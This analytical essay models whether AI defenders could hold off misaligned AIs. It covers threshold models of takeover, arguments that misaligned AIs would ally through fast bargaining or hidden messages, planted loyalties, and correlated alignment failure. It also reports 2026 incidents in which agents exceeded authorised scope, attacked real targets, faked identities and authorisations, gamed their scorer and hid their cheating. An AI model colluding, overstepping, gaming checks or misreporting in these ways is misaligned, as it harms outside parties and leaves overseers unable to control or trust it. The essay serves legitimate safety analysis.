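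Defenders can also influence expectations. A quick public defeat of the first rogue AI would lower everyone else's estimate of the chance of success, while a failed response, or a rumour of one, would raise it. Defenders would also do better to act early, since a bloc that will join only after two others have joined never will if somebody disconnects the first one in time. The riot model has no police who step in early, so it probably exaggerates how far a slow takeover would spread.

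#### A little randomness

In the simple model, everyone follows their threshold exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaces this rule with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as participation approaches the threshold, and it also lets people drop out. At the lower of the model's two main noise settings, a person's error rate averages about 3 per cent.

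Macy and Evtushenko found that randomness in individuals' decisions makes a crowd easier to predict when there is a gap in its thresholds, because somebody eventually joins by mistake and the riot continues past the gap. In the example of the ten blocs, their formula gives each of the two blocs that are waiting for two others about a 12 per cent chance of joining in any one round, so a takeover that stopped at one bloc might well start again after a few rounds.

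They also found that chance can start a riot that nobody intended. If everyone in a crowd has a threshold of one, meaning they will riot once one other person does, nobody goes first, and the crowd waits forever unless someone acts by mistake. The AI equivalent would be a world where every test finds no rogue systems, but every system would go rogue if one other did. The first rogue could then come from a malfunction, or from a person who deliberately builds one. Randomness makes outcomes depend more on how strongly the members want to act and less on lucky gaps between their thresholds, so defenders should not count on a gap lasting.

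The analogy has limits. Macy and Evtushenko found that the effects of chance grow with the size of the group, and the number of independent AI decision-makers may be small. If all copies of a model decide the same way, there may be only five or ten blocs, and one bloc's change of mind could add a tenth or a fifth of the world's capacity to the attack. An AI also cannot wait for enough others to join if it cannot tell whether they have, though it might guess.

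### Whether misaligned AIs would unite

Conditional joiners may have different goals from the AI that starts the takeover, and whether misaligned AIs with different goals would side with one another against people has long been disputed. Suppose that aligned systems have 40 per cent of capacity, six unrelated misaligned AIs have 10 per cent each, and defenders need three times the attackers' capacity. The defenders can stop any one of the six, which takes 30 per cent, if the other five stay out of it. Stopping two at once takes 60 per cent, so an alliance between any two would defeat the defenders.

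#### The case that they would

The best argument for an alliance between misaligned AIs relies on how fast they can talk, and does not require them to trust or like one another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* makes this argument with a story about a clever member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land two rival colonial powers want. The powers hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, so he offers to help one of them trap the other. But before he meets that power again, its diplomats meet their rivals many times. They hint at his offer to win small concessions, and the rivals work out what he is planning and make a better offer than he could. The two powers then divide the territory.

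The tribe loses because it seldom takes part in the negotiations. In the same way, the essay argues, AIs could make and revise thousands of proposals among themselves while people were reading the first one. It also gives more exotic reasons to expect an alliance, including messages hidden in ordinary text and an agreement to build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI risk, also mentions a joint successor and suggests that AIs might merge their minds to avoid wasteful competition.

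Karnofsky adds, in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, that AIs might be willing to reshape the world radically, which would make it easier for them to partner with one another than with people. Like Finnveden, he suggests that they could defeat humanity first and divide the world afterwards. AIs from different developers might also have similar goals already, if common training methods tend to produce the same unintended aim.

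Yudkowsky and Soares expect that rewarding AIs for informing on each other will stop working. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares people to a few children who govern a city of sociopaths and keep a chest of treasure for anyone who reports a plot. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most dangerous time would be when people use misaligned AIs to help build an aligned superintelligence, because success would end those AIs' chances of gaining control. Even AIs that had been competing with one another would then have a strong reason to cooperate.

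#### The case that they would not

A reader of the essay about the colonial powers objected that it attacks a straw man. The reader argued that misaligned AIs with random goals are rivals of one another as much as of people, whereas AIs partly aligned with humanity have something in common and so would be the natural core of a coalition. The misaligned AIs might form a coalition in response, but only one of convenience, like that of the Axis powers in the Second World War, who would probably have fought one another if they had won.

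Carlsmith lists what someone who predicts an alliance of misaligned AIs has to explain. All the AIs the alliance needs must be misaligned at once. They must be able to coordinate, and it must be in their interest, although each ally reduces the share of power that the others can expect. They must also prefer this alliance to others, including one with a group of people who would keep a real share of control. He distinguishes AIs that cooperate because they have the same goals from AIs that make a deal. Copies of one model seem most likely to have the same goals, but they might not if each copy wants power for itself, as clones of a ruthless egoist would.

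Several other writers doubt that AIs would feel natural solidarity. *Scheming Is Less Rational than X-risk Tropes Suggest* calls it a failure of imagination to think in terms of "team human" and "team AI", since there is no particular reason to expect AIs to treat one another well. Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, expects that many misaligned AIs will either care mainly about themselves or be unsure what they would want after reflection. An AI that doesn't know its own goals can hardly be sure that another AI shares them. A reader objected that such an AI might still believe that all misaligned AIs would eventually arrive at similar values, as some people believe about human morality.

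#### What an ally can offer

A simple calculation can illustrate both sides' claims about how much people would have to offer. Suppose that the six misaligned AIs would divide the world equally if they won, and that people offer a tenth of it to the first one that exposes the plot. If failure is worth nothing, staying in the plot is better only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent, because a sixth multiplied by 0.6 is a tenth. A risk that the other plotters will cheat raises this threshold. But if success is nearly certain, people would have to offer more than a sixth, and the informer would have to believe that they would keep their promise. The treasure chest of Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore most useful early, while takeovers are still risky.

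People's position as allies weakens in another way as AIs improve. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses the relationship using the mathematician John Nash's bargaining theory. In the simplest version, each party gets what it could expect without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. That expectation depends partly on what each party can do to the other. Suppose an AI and its human partners have 100 to divide. If a conflict would leave the AI with 80 and the people with nothing, they will agree on 90 for the AI and 10 for the people. If the people could switch off enough machines that a conflict would leave the AI with 40 and them with 10, they will agree on 65 and 35. Losing control of the machines would therefore cut the people's share from 35 to 10, even if the AI never attacked.

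*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more optimistic that rivalry could protect people without any alliance. It argues that a misaligned and vastly stronger AI would not necessarily cause catastrophe. In one of its cases, people are too weak to punish a superintelligence, but it has to compete with rivals for what people produce. This protection would presumably last only while human work was worth competing for and the rivals had not agreed to divide it up.

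Neither historical comparison is conclusive. The Axis powers did distrust one another, but their alliance lasted for years, and AIs that united for a takeover would need to stay united only until people had lost control. Colonial powers often did ally with local peoples against rival powers, as Britain and France both did with Native American nations in the 1750s. Those nations gained influence from the rivalry, but lost most of that influence once France had been defeated.

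The story of the two colonial powers also leaves out aligned AIs. As with Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences, the argument is weaker if some of the AIs can bargain on people's behalf as fast as the others, though the common training and the high stakes remain.

A careful planner would probably count misaligned AIs as separate opponents while their operators control which systems can talk to each other, and as a single opponent once the operators lose that control.

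## Independent and correlated alignment failures

Misaligned AIs can join forces only if several exist at once, which depends partly on whether one developer's alignment failure makes another's more likely. This correlation also affects how far to trust the threshold rule, which treats the aligned share as a known number. Defenders won't know the share in advance and can at best estimate the probability that it will fall below what they need. That probability can vary greatly with the correlation, even if the average share stays the same.

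### Ten developers

Suppose ten developers each run a tenth of the world's AI capacity, and each has a 10 per cent chance of ending up with misaligned systems. The misaligned systems all attack together and the aligned ones all defend. The average aligned share is then 90 per cent, which satisfies the threshold rule for any attack-defence ratio $k$ up to 9.

With $m$ misaligned developers, the defence holds when $10 - m \ge km$, so $m$ can be at most $10/(1+k)$. The defence can survive five misaligned developers if $k$ is 1, two if $k$ is 3, and only one if $k$ is 9.

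If the failures are independent, the chance of exactly $m$ misaligned developers is

$$P(m) = \binom{10}{m}\, 0.1^m \, 0.9^{10-m}$$

The chance that no developer is misaligned is 34.9 per cent. The chance is 38.7 per cent for one misaligned developer, 19.4 per cent for two, 5.7 per cent for three and 1.3 per cent for more than three. With $k = 9$, the defence fails if two or more developers are misaligned, which has a 26 per cent chance. With $k = 3$, it fails if three or more are misaligned, a 7.0 per cent chance. With $k = 1$, it fails if six or more are misaligned, a 0.015 per cent chance, or about one in 6,800.

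Now suppose that all ten use a training technique with a hidden flaw that makes them all misaligned together 2 per cent of the time. To keep each developer's overall risk at 10 per cent, its separate risk $x$ has to satisfy $0.02 + 0.98x = 0.10$, which makes $x$ about 8.2 per cent. The defence fails whenever the flaw misaligns all ten. In the other 98 per cent of cases, with $k = 3$, it fails if three or more developers fail separately, which has a 4.2 per cent chance. The total chance of failure is therefore $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.042$, or 6.1 per cent.

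In the extreme case, all ten developers run the same system under different brand names. Their AIs are then either all aligned or all misaligned, so the defence fails 10 per cent of the time whatever the ratio.

| How the failures are related | $k = 1$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.015% | 7.0% | 26% |
| All ten fail together 2% of the time | 2.0% | 6.1% | 21% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

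When $k$ is 1, the small shared risk makes defeat more than a hundred times as likely. Defeat takes six simultaneous failures, which almost never happen when failures are independent, but a shared cause makes all ten fail at once.

When $k$ is 9, the margin is already thin, and the same shared cause helps a little. The average number of misaligned developers is one in every row of the table, so if the failures bunch together in a few worlds, fewer are left in the others. Similarly, an office that can run on half its staff does better when absences are spread out, but one that has to close whenever two people are missing does better when absences fall on the same day.

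The small improvement at $k = 3$ depends on the shared cause affecting every developer. Suppose instead that the developers split into two camps of five, each with its own training method, and that each method independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing for its whole camp. Each developer's risk is still 10 per cent. With $k = 1$, the defence loses only if both methods fail, a 1 per cent chance, because it can just hold at five against five. With $k = 3$ or 9, it loses if either method fails, a 19 per cent chance. At $k = 3$, that is worse than having either ten independent developers or just one.

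### How many independent developers ten are worth

Statisticians measure how closely two failures go together with a correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If the outcome for one developer has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ independent outcomes has variance $\sigma^2/n$. When every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of $1 + (n-1)\rho$. The $n$ developers therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones would:

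$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

In the example with the 2 per cent flaw, any two developers both fail 2.65 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent if they were independent. This gives a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.18, so the ten developers are equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to 5.2. As more developers with the same flaw are added, the effective number rises towards a limit of $1/\rho$, here about 5.4.

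The effective number measures how much the aligned share varies, which is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Four independent developers facing a ratio of 1 would lose 0.37 per cent of the time. The ten correlated developers, whose effective number is almost four, would lose 2 per cent of the time. When $k$ is low, the effective number makes the defence look safer than it is, so anyone who uses it should also ask how likely all the developers are to fail at once.

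Developers also differ in size. If developer $i$ has a share $s_i$ of capacity, and failures are independent, the equivalent number of equal developers is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Economists use the sum in the denominator, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure how concentrated a market is. Ten developers, one with 55 per cent of capacity and nine with 5 per cent each, count as about three. With $k = 1$ their defence fails 10 per cent of the time, compared with 0.015 per cent for ten equal ones, because the failure of the largest is enough. On Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power they use, the five leading American developers count as about 4.5 equal ones. With a correlation of 0.18 between them as well, they would count as fewer than three. (If $H$ is the sum of squared shares, the combined formula is $1/(H + \rho(1-H))$.)

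#### Ten thousand copies

A developer that uses ten thousand copies of one model to monitor for rogue AI does not get ten thousand independent checks. Still, one copy may miss a clue that another notices, because each sees a different part of the problem and models usually choose their words with some randomness. More copies help against these mistakes. If each copy independently misread a log file one time in ten, a majority vote among a hundred copies would almost never be wrong.

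Misalignment is different because it comes from the weights, which all the copies share. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the model is disloyal, there is also a 2 per cent chance that the whole guard is. Ten thousand copies would be worth a hundred independent checks only if the correlation between their failures were below 0.01. At a correlation of 0.9, they would be worth 1.1 independent checks.

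### What juries, pumps and programs have in common

The mathematics dates from 1785, when the French philosopher Condorcet proved that if each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors' errors are independent, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote, and a very large one is almost certain to. A majority vote corresponds to an attack-defence ratio of 1.

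Alignment failures at different AI companies are rarely independent, even if the companies never share code. The same is true of the votes of jurors who never speak to one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but voters still share evidence, language, methods and even a hot courtroom, and a misleading witness misleads all of them.

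*Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) reviews attempts to extend the theorem to correlated votes. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that its conclusions still hold if the average correlation between votes is below a limit, and that this limit is lower for larger juries. By Kaniovski's own result, three jurors who are each right 90 per cent of the time reach a wrong majority verdict 2.8 per cent of the time if their votes are independent, and 7.1 per cent of the time if each pair of votes has a correlation of 0.2.

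How very large groups perform depends on where the correlation comes from. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters (a measure of how much they vary together) shrinks as the population grows. When a shared cause affects everyone, the average covariance does not shrink. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) conclude more modestly that, with realistic voters, large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In the ten-developer example with $k = 1$, adding developers could reduce the risk of defeat to 2 per cent but no lower.

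Voting theorists have also found the crossover shown in the table. For juries of equally competent and equally correlated members, there is a quota at which correlation does not change the chance of a correct verdict. Correlation lowers that chance if the jury needs fewer votes than this quota and raises it if the jury needs more.

#### Common causes in engineering

Engineers encountered the problem of correlated failures in machines with redundant parts. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define common cause failures as events in which several components fail because of one shared cause, and trace the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 American reactor safety study. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, attributes a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures to causes that disable all the components together.

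Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in ten thousand. If 10 per cent of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables every pump (a $\beta$ of 10 per cent), both fail about one time in 900. A third pump would cut the risk of total failure to one in a million if failures were independent, but only to about one in a thousand with the shared cause. The flaw that hits all ten developers 2 per cent of the time corresponds to a $\beta$ of 20 per cent in the beta-factor model.

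Correlation can also make industrial systems fail less often. A customer of exida, an industrial safety company, asked why increasing $\beta$ made a four-part system look safer. The system needed all four parts to work. If each part fails 1 per cent of the time independently, at least one fails 3.9 per cent of the time. If they always fail together, the system fails only 1 per cent of the time.

Guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has analysts group components that are alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because such components are likely to fail from the same cause. A lineage of AI models would easily qualify as such a group. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) discusses a method that also ties estimates of these shared failures to particular causes. For AI, that would improve on a single $\rho$, since two developers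 who share training data face different risks from two who share weights.

#### Twenty-seven programs

The best-known test of whether failures are independent used software. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and following the majority. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes an experiment in which students at two American universities each wrote a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. The program had to examine radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 programs on a million more.

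Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such cases if the failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where independence would predict fewer than one. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

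This happened because some parts of a problem are hard, and people who have never met can get them wrong in the same way. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Drawing students from different universities did not help, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

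Knight and Leveson tested only one small program, at most about a thousand lines long, and concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and the two researchers published a reply. The result is at most suggestive for AI, since aligning a model is very different from checking angles. But it is hard to argue that alignment has fewer difficult spots where every team might go wrong.

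Testing cannot easily show whether alignment failures are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify the assumption that separate versions of a program fail independently. AI developers have a harder problem, because a flaw with a 2 per cent chance of making all their AIs misaligned would do so on average in one world out of fifty, and we can observe only one.

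### What AI systems could share

At least five things could make AI systems fail together. They differ in how many systems they affect and in whether those systems would also be on the same side.

| Shared cause | Which systems it could affect | Would they act together? |
|---|---|---|
| Common weights | All copies of a model, and versions that other companies adapt from it | Easily, if the copies want the same thing |
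| Training data | Any models that learned from the same text, including text that another model wrote | Not for this reason alone |
| Training methods | Most developers, since techniques spread through papers and staff | Only if the methods produce the same goal, or the AIs make a deal |
| One model training its successors | Every later generation, and other companies' models if they use it for research | Possibly, if it passes on its own aims |
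| A planted loyalty | Every system into which someone has inserted it | Yes, that is its purpose |

Counting companies would miss most of the correlation between alignment failures. Two rival companies might have separate model weights and data centres but hire from the same universities, train on the same web pages and use the same AI assistant to write their training code. The assistant may matter most in the long run, because its influence would grow with each generation of models it helped to build.

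A planted loyalty corresponds to the password in the museum guards example. An employee, a government or an AI could train a model to serve some hidden party whenever a certain signal appears, and the model could still pass every ordinary test. This is the only cause in the table that someone would introduce on purpose, so its probability depends more on who has access to the training process than on how difficult alignment is.

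#### Failing together and acting together

The ten-developer calculation assumes that every misaligned system joins the same attack. But AIs that become misaligned through a shared cause may not cooperate if each wants power for itself, and AIs that become misaligned for unrelated reasons could still agree to work together.

Suppose the misaligned developers' systems never cooperate, so that each attacks at a different time while the others stand aside, and the defenders lose little in each fight. With $k = 3$, the defenders need only 30 per cent of capacity to stop one attacker with 10 per cent, so they lose only if eight or more developers are misaligned. If the failures are independent, the chance that the defenders lose drops from 7.0 per cent to less than one in a million. With the 2 per cent shared flaw, it drops only from 6.1 to 2.0 per cent. Preventing misaligned AIs from cooperating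 would remove nearly all of the risk from separate failures but none of the risk that every developer's alignment fails at once, because then there would be no aligned AI to mount a defence.

It would also not help at a ratio of 9, where stopping one attacker with 10 per cent of capacity takes all nine other developers. Two misaligned developers would therefore defeat the defence whether or not they had communicated.

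A flaw shared by two models might appear in them months apart, perhaps because one company gives its model control of money in March and the other waits until October. That would leave time to repair the second model. The flaw is much more dangerous if a single event, such as an AI's first credible attempt at a takeover, triggers it in every model at once.

### Will all AIs be alike?

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that the first advanced AI systems will probably be very similar, and that this matters more than how fast they arrive. Training a model costs far more than running it, so whoever trains the first one can run many copies, and most organisations will find it cheaper to license it than to build their own. Those that build their own, perhaps for national security, will copy the method that worked, since a failed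 training run is expensive. Developers will then use each AI to help build the next. Less careful groups will eventually be able to build similar systems, but by then those systems will be too far behind the leading ones to threaten anyone.

If he is right, aligned and misaligned AIs will hardly ever exist side by side, because all AIs will be aligned to about the same degree, well or badly. This is the bottom row of the table, where a balance of power protects nobody. The attack-defence ratio and the number of developers would drop out of the calculation, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on how well the first advanced system is aligned.

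One commenter on the post objected that AIs can be alike in some respects and not in others. He expected them to have similar algorithms but different data in fine-tuning, the final stage of training, which adapts a model to a task. He thought alignment would depend heavily on that stage. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning only directs it to a task it can already do and leaves its aims unchanged. They therefore disagree about when a model acquires its aims. Models that different companies adapt from the same base model would share its aims if those form in general training, but might not if they form in fine-tuning.

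Another participant argued from history that rival technologies of the same period tend to look alike. On every side, nearly all the fighter planes of the First World War were biplanes of cloth stretched over a frame, and nearly all those of the Second were metal monoplanes. A reader answered with the Manhattan Project, which developed two different atomic bombs at once because nobody knew which would work, and both did. The example suggests that developers can pursue different designs when they are afraid of failing, though the American government paid for both bombs, and competing companies may each prefer the design that looks safest to investors.

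Hubinger's prediction looks half right so far. Most organisations license models from others, but several companies have trained their own leading models, and no single lineage dominates. Experiments are needed to find out how similar these models are in the ways that matter for alignment.

#### Would there be a warning?

Hubinger thinks similarity among the AIs would also make people less likely to get a warning before a serious attack. A lone deceptive AI might strike early because its developer could otherwise replace it with a system that has other goals. An AI whose replacement would probably share its goals could wait until all the AIs can act together.

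Hubinger's critic thought most kinds of warning would still occur if AIs were similar. A misaligned AI might attempt a deception it isn't clever enough to carry off, or researchers might catch one in training. The only kind he thought similarity clearly makes rarer is one AI exposing another. He also doubted that similar AIs would cooperate easily, since people are similar to one another and still fail to cooperate. He questioned why misaligned AIs should all have the same goals. Hubinger expects them to, because the same training process favours the same simple substitutes for what developers wanted.

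Hubinger and the critic were partly using "warning" to mean different things. The critic counted anything that could convince experts, even a deception that researchers catch in training. Hubinger answered that studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory is different from having Chernobyl as an example. For a balance of power, it may be more useful to ask how many aligned defenders remain after the first visible failure. With ten independent developers, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is misaligned, and in that case usually eight or nine others are in a position to respond. If the failures are fully shared, all ten are misaligned together and no aligned defender remains.

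### The cost of diversity

That 65 per cent also depends on there being ten developers. With only one, the chance of a misaligned system is 10 per cent. Each additional developer adds a defender if its systems are aligned and an attacker if they aren't. Whether the added defenders outweigh the added attackers depends on $k$, as this table shows for developers of equal size whose failures are independent.

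| Number of developers | At least one is misaligned | Defence fails, $k = 1$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 9$ | $k = 99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.015% | 7.0% | 26% | 65% |
| 100 | Almost certain | Close to 0 | Under 0.01% | 42% | Almost certain |

As the number of separate AIs grows, the misaligned share settles near 10 per cent. With enough AIs, the aligned ones are almost sure to hold off the rest if $k$ is below 9, and almost sure to lose if it is above 9. Having many separate AIs therefore helps most where defence is easy. Buterin would spread AI widely and Herd would limit it to a few owners, and each is right under their own assumptions about $k$.

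Adding a few developers can be worse than adding none, even when having many developers would be safe. With $k = 3$, a second developer raises the chance of defeat from 10 to 19 per cent, and a third raises it to 27 per cent, because one misaligned developer is still enough to win. A fourth lowers it to 5.2 per cent, because a single misaligned developer then faces three defenders.

These figures assume that the number of developers doesn't affect how careful each one is. If ten companies have to divide a limited supply of safety researchers, or cut corners to keep up with one another, each may be riskier than a single company would have been. If each one's risk doubled to 20 per cent, ten independent developers would lose 0.6 per cent of the time with $k = 1$, which is far better than one careful developer's 10 per cent. With $k = 3$, they would lose 32 per cent of the time.

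Cost used to be the other main obstacle to diversity, since writing a program three times costs about three times as much. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) recounts that this kept the idea mostly within safety-critical industries until language models made code cheap and people began experimenting with it again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share its blind spots. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for ways their designs could fail together and change the designs accordingly, rather than relying on chance to make them different.

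AI developers could do the same without creating more contenders for power. A company might train several small monitors on different data and with different methods, and allow them only to raise an alarm. A small misaligned monitor would add very little capacity to an attack, while an aligned one might detect a problem that every copy of the main model had missed.

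## What tests and incidents show about reliability and correlation

The 0.9 reliability and the 2 per cent shared flaw in the earlier calculations were made-up numbers. Nobody has measured how aligned AIs behave during a real takeover attempt, because there hasn't been one. The closest evidence comes from tests in which AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using software tools) went beyond what people had authorised, and from an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of them did so together. Experiments on how similar different models are also give some evidence about correlation.

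### How often agents overstep

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, counts a model as cheating if it takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried this at least sometimes in AISI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

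A few days after AISI published those figures, its own tests affected outsiders. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and made up several online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

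| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five, and Sol in one of 35 runs. With so few runs, Sol's true rate could be as high as 13 per cent.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had also misconfigured some prompts, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of scope. The prompt named several systems as off limits but, as OpenAI points out in its account of the runs, did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. Some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so misconfigured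 prompts do not fully explain the behavior. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

Ordinary customers use models with the filters that were missing from AISI's tests, so these rates probably overstate how often deployed systems would do the same. A rogue AI running on stolen servers would have no filters, so AISI's conditions are more realistic for that case.

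The nine Mythos 5 runs are also not independent evidence. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity.

#### Two tests that disagree

In September 2026, two tests ranked the same pair of models in opposite orders. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time in its own test and Astra never had. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's blog post, complained that the launch announcement left out less flattering results from outside testers. AISI had tested a pre-release Astra in a full simulation, again with the cyber classifiers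 off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for, on out-of-scope targets, in 29.2 per cent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install.)

Both results could be right. OpenAI measured whether a model strays from its target, while AISI measured whether it completes a long and difficult attack. Completing one takes skill as well as willingness, so a less skilled model might try just as often without being counted. OpenAI also claims, in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. A model can get better at avoiding common failures and still become more dangerous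 when it does fail.

None of these percentages is a value of the reliability $q$, because overstepping to finish a task is a different failure from joining an attacker. A model that oversteps might still report an attacker. If 29.2 per cent of Astra's copies did change sides, $q$ would be 0.71, too low for even a fully aligned world to survive a ratio of 3.

### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks it used to measure its models' abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

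OpenAI then shared about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning with two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The share of agents that joined depends on which agents one counts.

| Group of agents | Size | Share that joined the attack |
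|---|---|---|
| All agents in the experiments | Tens of thousands | Under 4% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents already active on the board when the attack began | 533 | Over 90% |

The first figure is the most reassuring but the least relevant, because most of those agents never had the choice. Many of the 500 agents that the second figure suggests declined were apparently not present during the attack. The third is the closest measure of the reliability that matters here, because it covers only agents that could see the attack and could have joined it, objected to it or reported it. Some of them may have taken part only briefly.

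#### Why so many joined at once

The agents shared nearly all the obvious causes of correlated failure. About 95 per cent of those in the attack were copies of one research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of Sol. Many had tasks that they could not complete in the permitted way. Before the incident, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 989 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. The research model had also learned in training that this kind of cheating worked. Agents had been using similar message boards since May, while OpenAI was still training that model, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

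Suppose that a group of agents meets such a situation one time in a hundred, that nine in ten of them join in whenever it happens, and that none misbehaves otherwise. Each agent would then fail only 0.9 per cent of the time, but the correlation between any two agents' failures would be about 0.9, so ten thousand agents would count as little more than one independent agent.

Sol agents may have been less likely to join the attack than the research model's agents. Sol accounted for 10 per cent (122 of 1,196) of the records that OpenAI selected because the agent had used the board, but only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. On these rough figures, about three in ten Sol agents joined, compared with about six in ten of the research model's. METR does not make this comparison, and the Sol agents may have been running at other times.

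The share of agents attacking rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed an important breakthrough. This resembles Granovetter's riot, in which people join once enough others have. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The breakthrough may also have made the attack look like the most useful project available, whatever the others were doing. METR's account supports a mixture of the two explanations. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents' training had included cooperating with other agents in certain cases. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns behind the incident.

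#### What the agents wanted

METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The AI classified 97 as seeking information about the program that would score their work, or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified 66 as interested in credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly, 44 as exploring opportunistically, 25 as following another agent's assignment, and 21 as trying to help their peers. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

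The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify answers they had obtained by cheating. They could have passed with the answers they had worked out on the first night.

None of these motives was to gain power over people. Most of the agents were trying to get a better score, and that was enough to draw about 700 of them into an attack on a company unrelated to their tasks. A balance-of-power argument that counts only systems seeking to rule as rogue would leave these agents out.

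They also cooperated more readily than the theories in the previous sections assume. They had separate tasks and rarely struck deals of the kind Carlsmith describes, yet most shared their discoveries freely, and METR noticed no free-riding. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task to get information for the others. Many of them, though not all, thought they had already spoiled their own chances and so had less to lose.

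Their coordination was far from perfect. Agents overwrote one another's work, and some pretended to have an authorisation that nobody had given them.

#### Who refused, and who told anyone

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents joined, so at most 53 stayed out for any reason. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. OpenAI wrote that some agents "walked away" from the group, but did not say how many.

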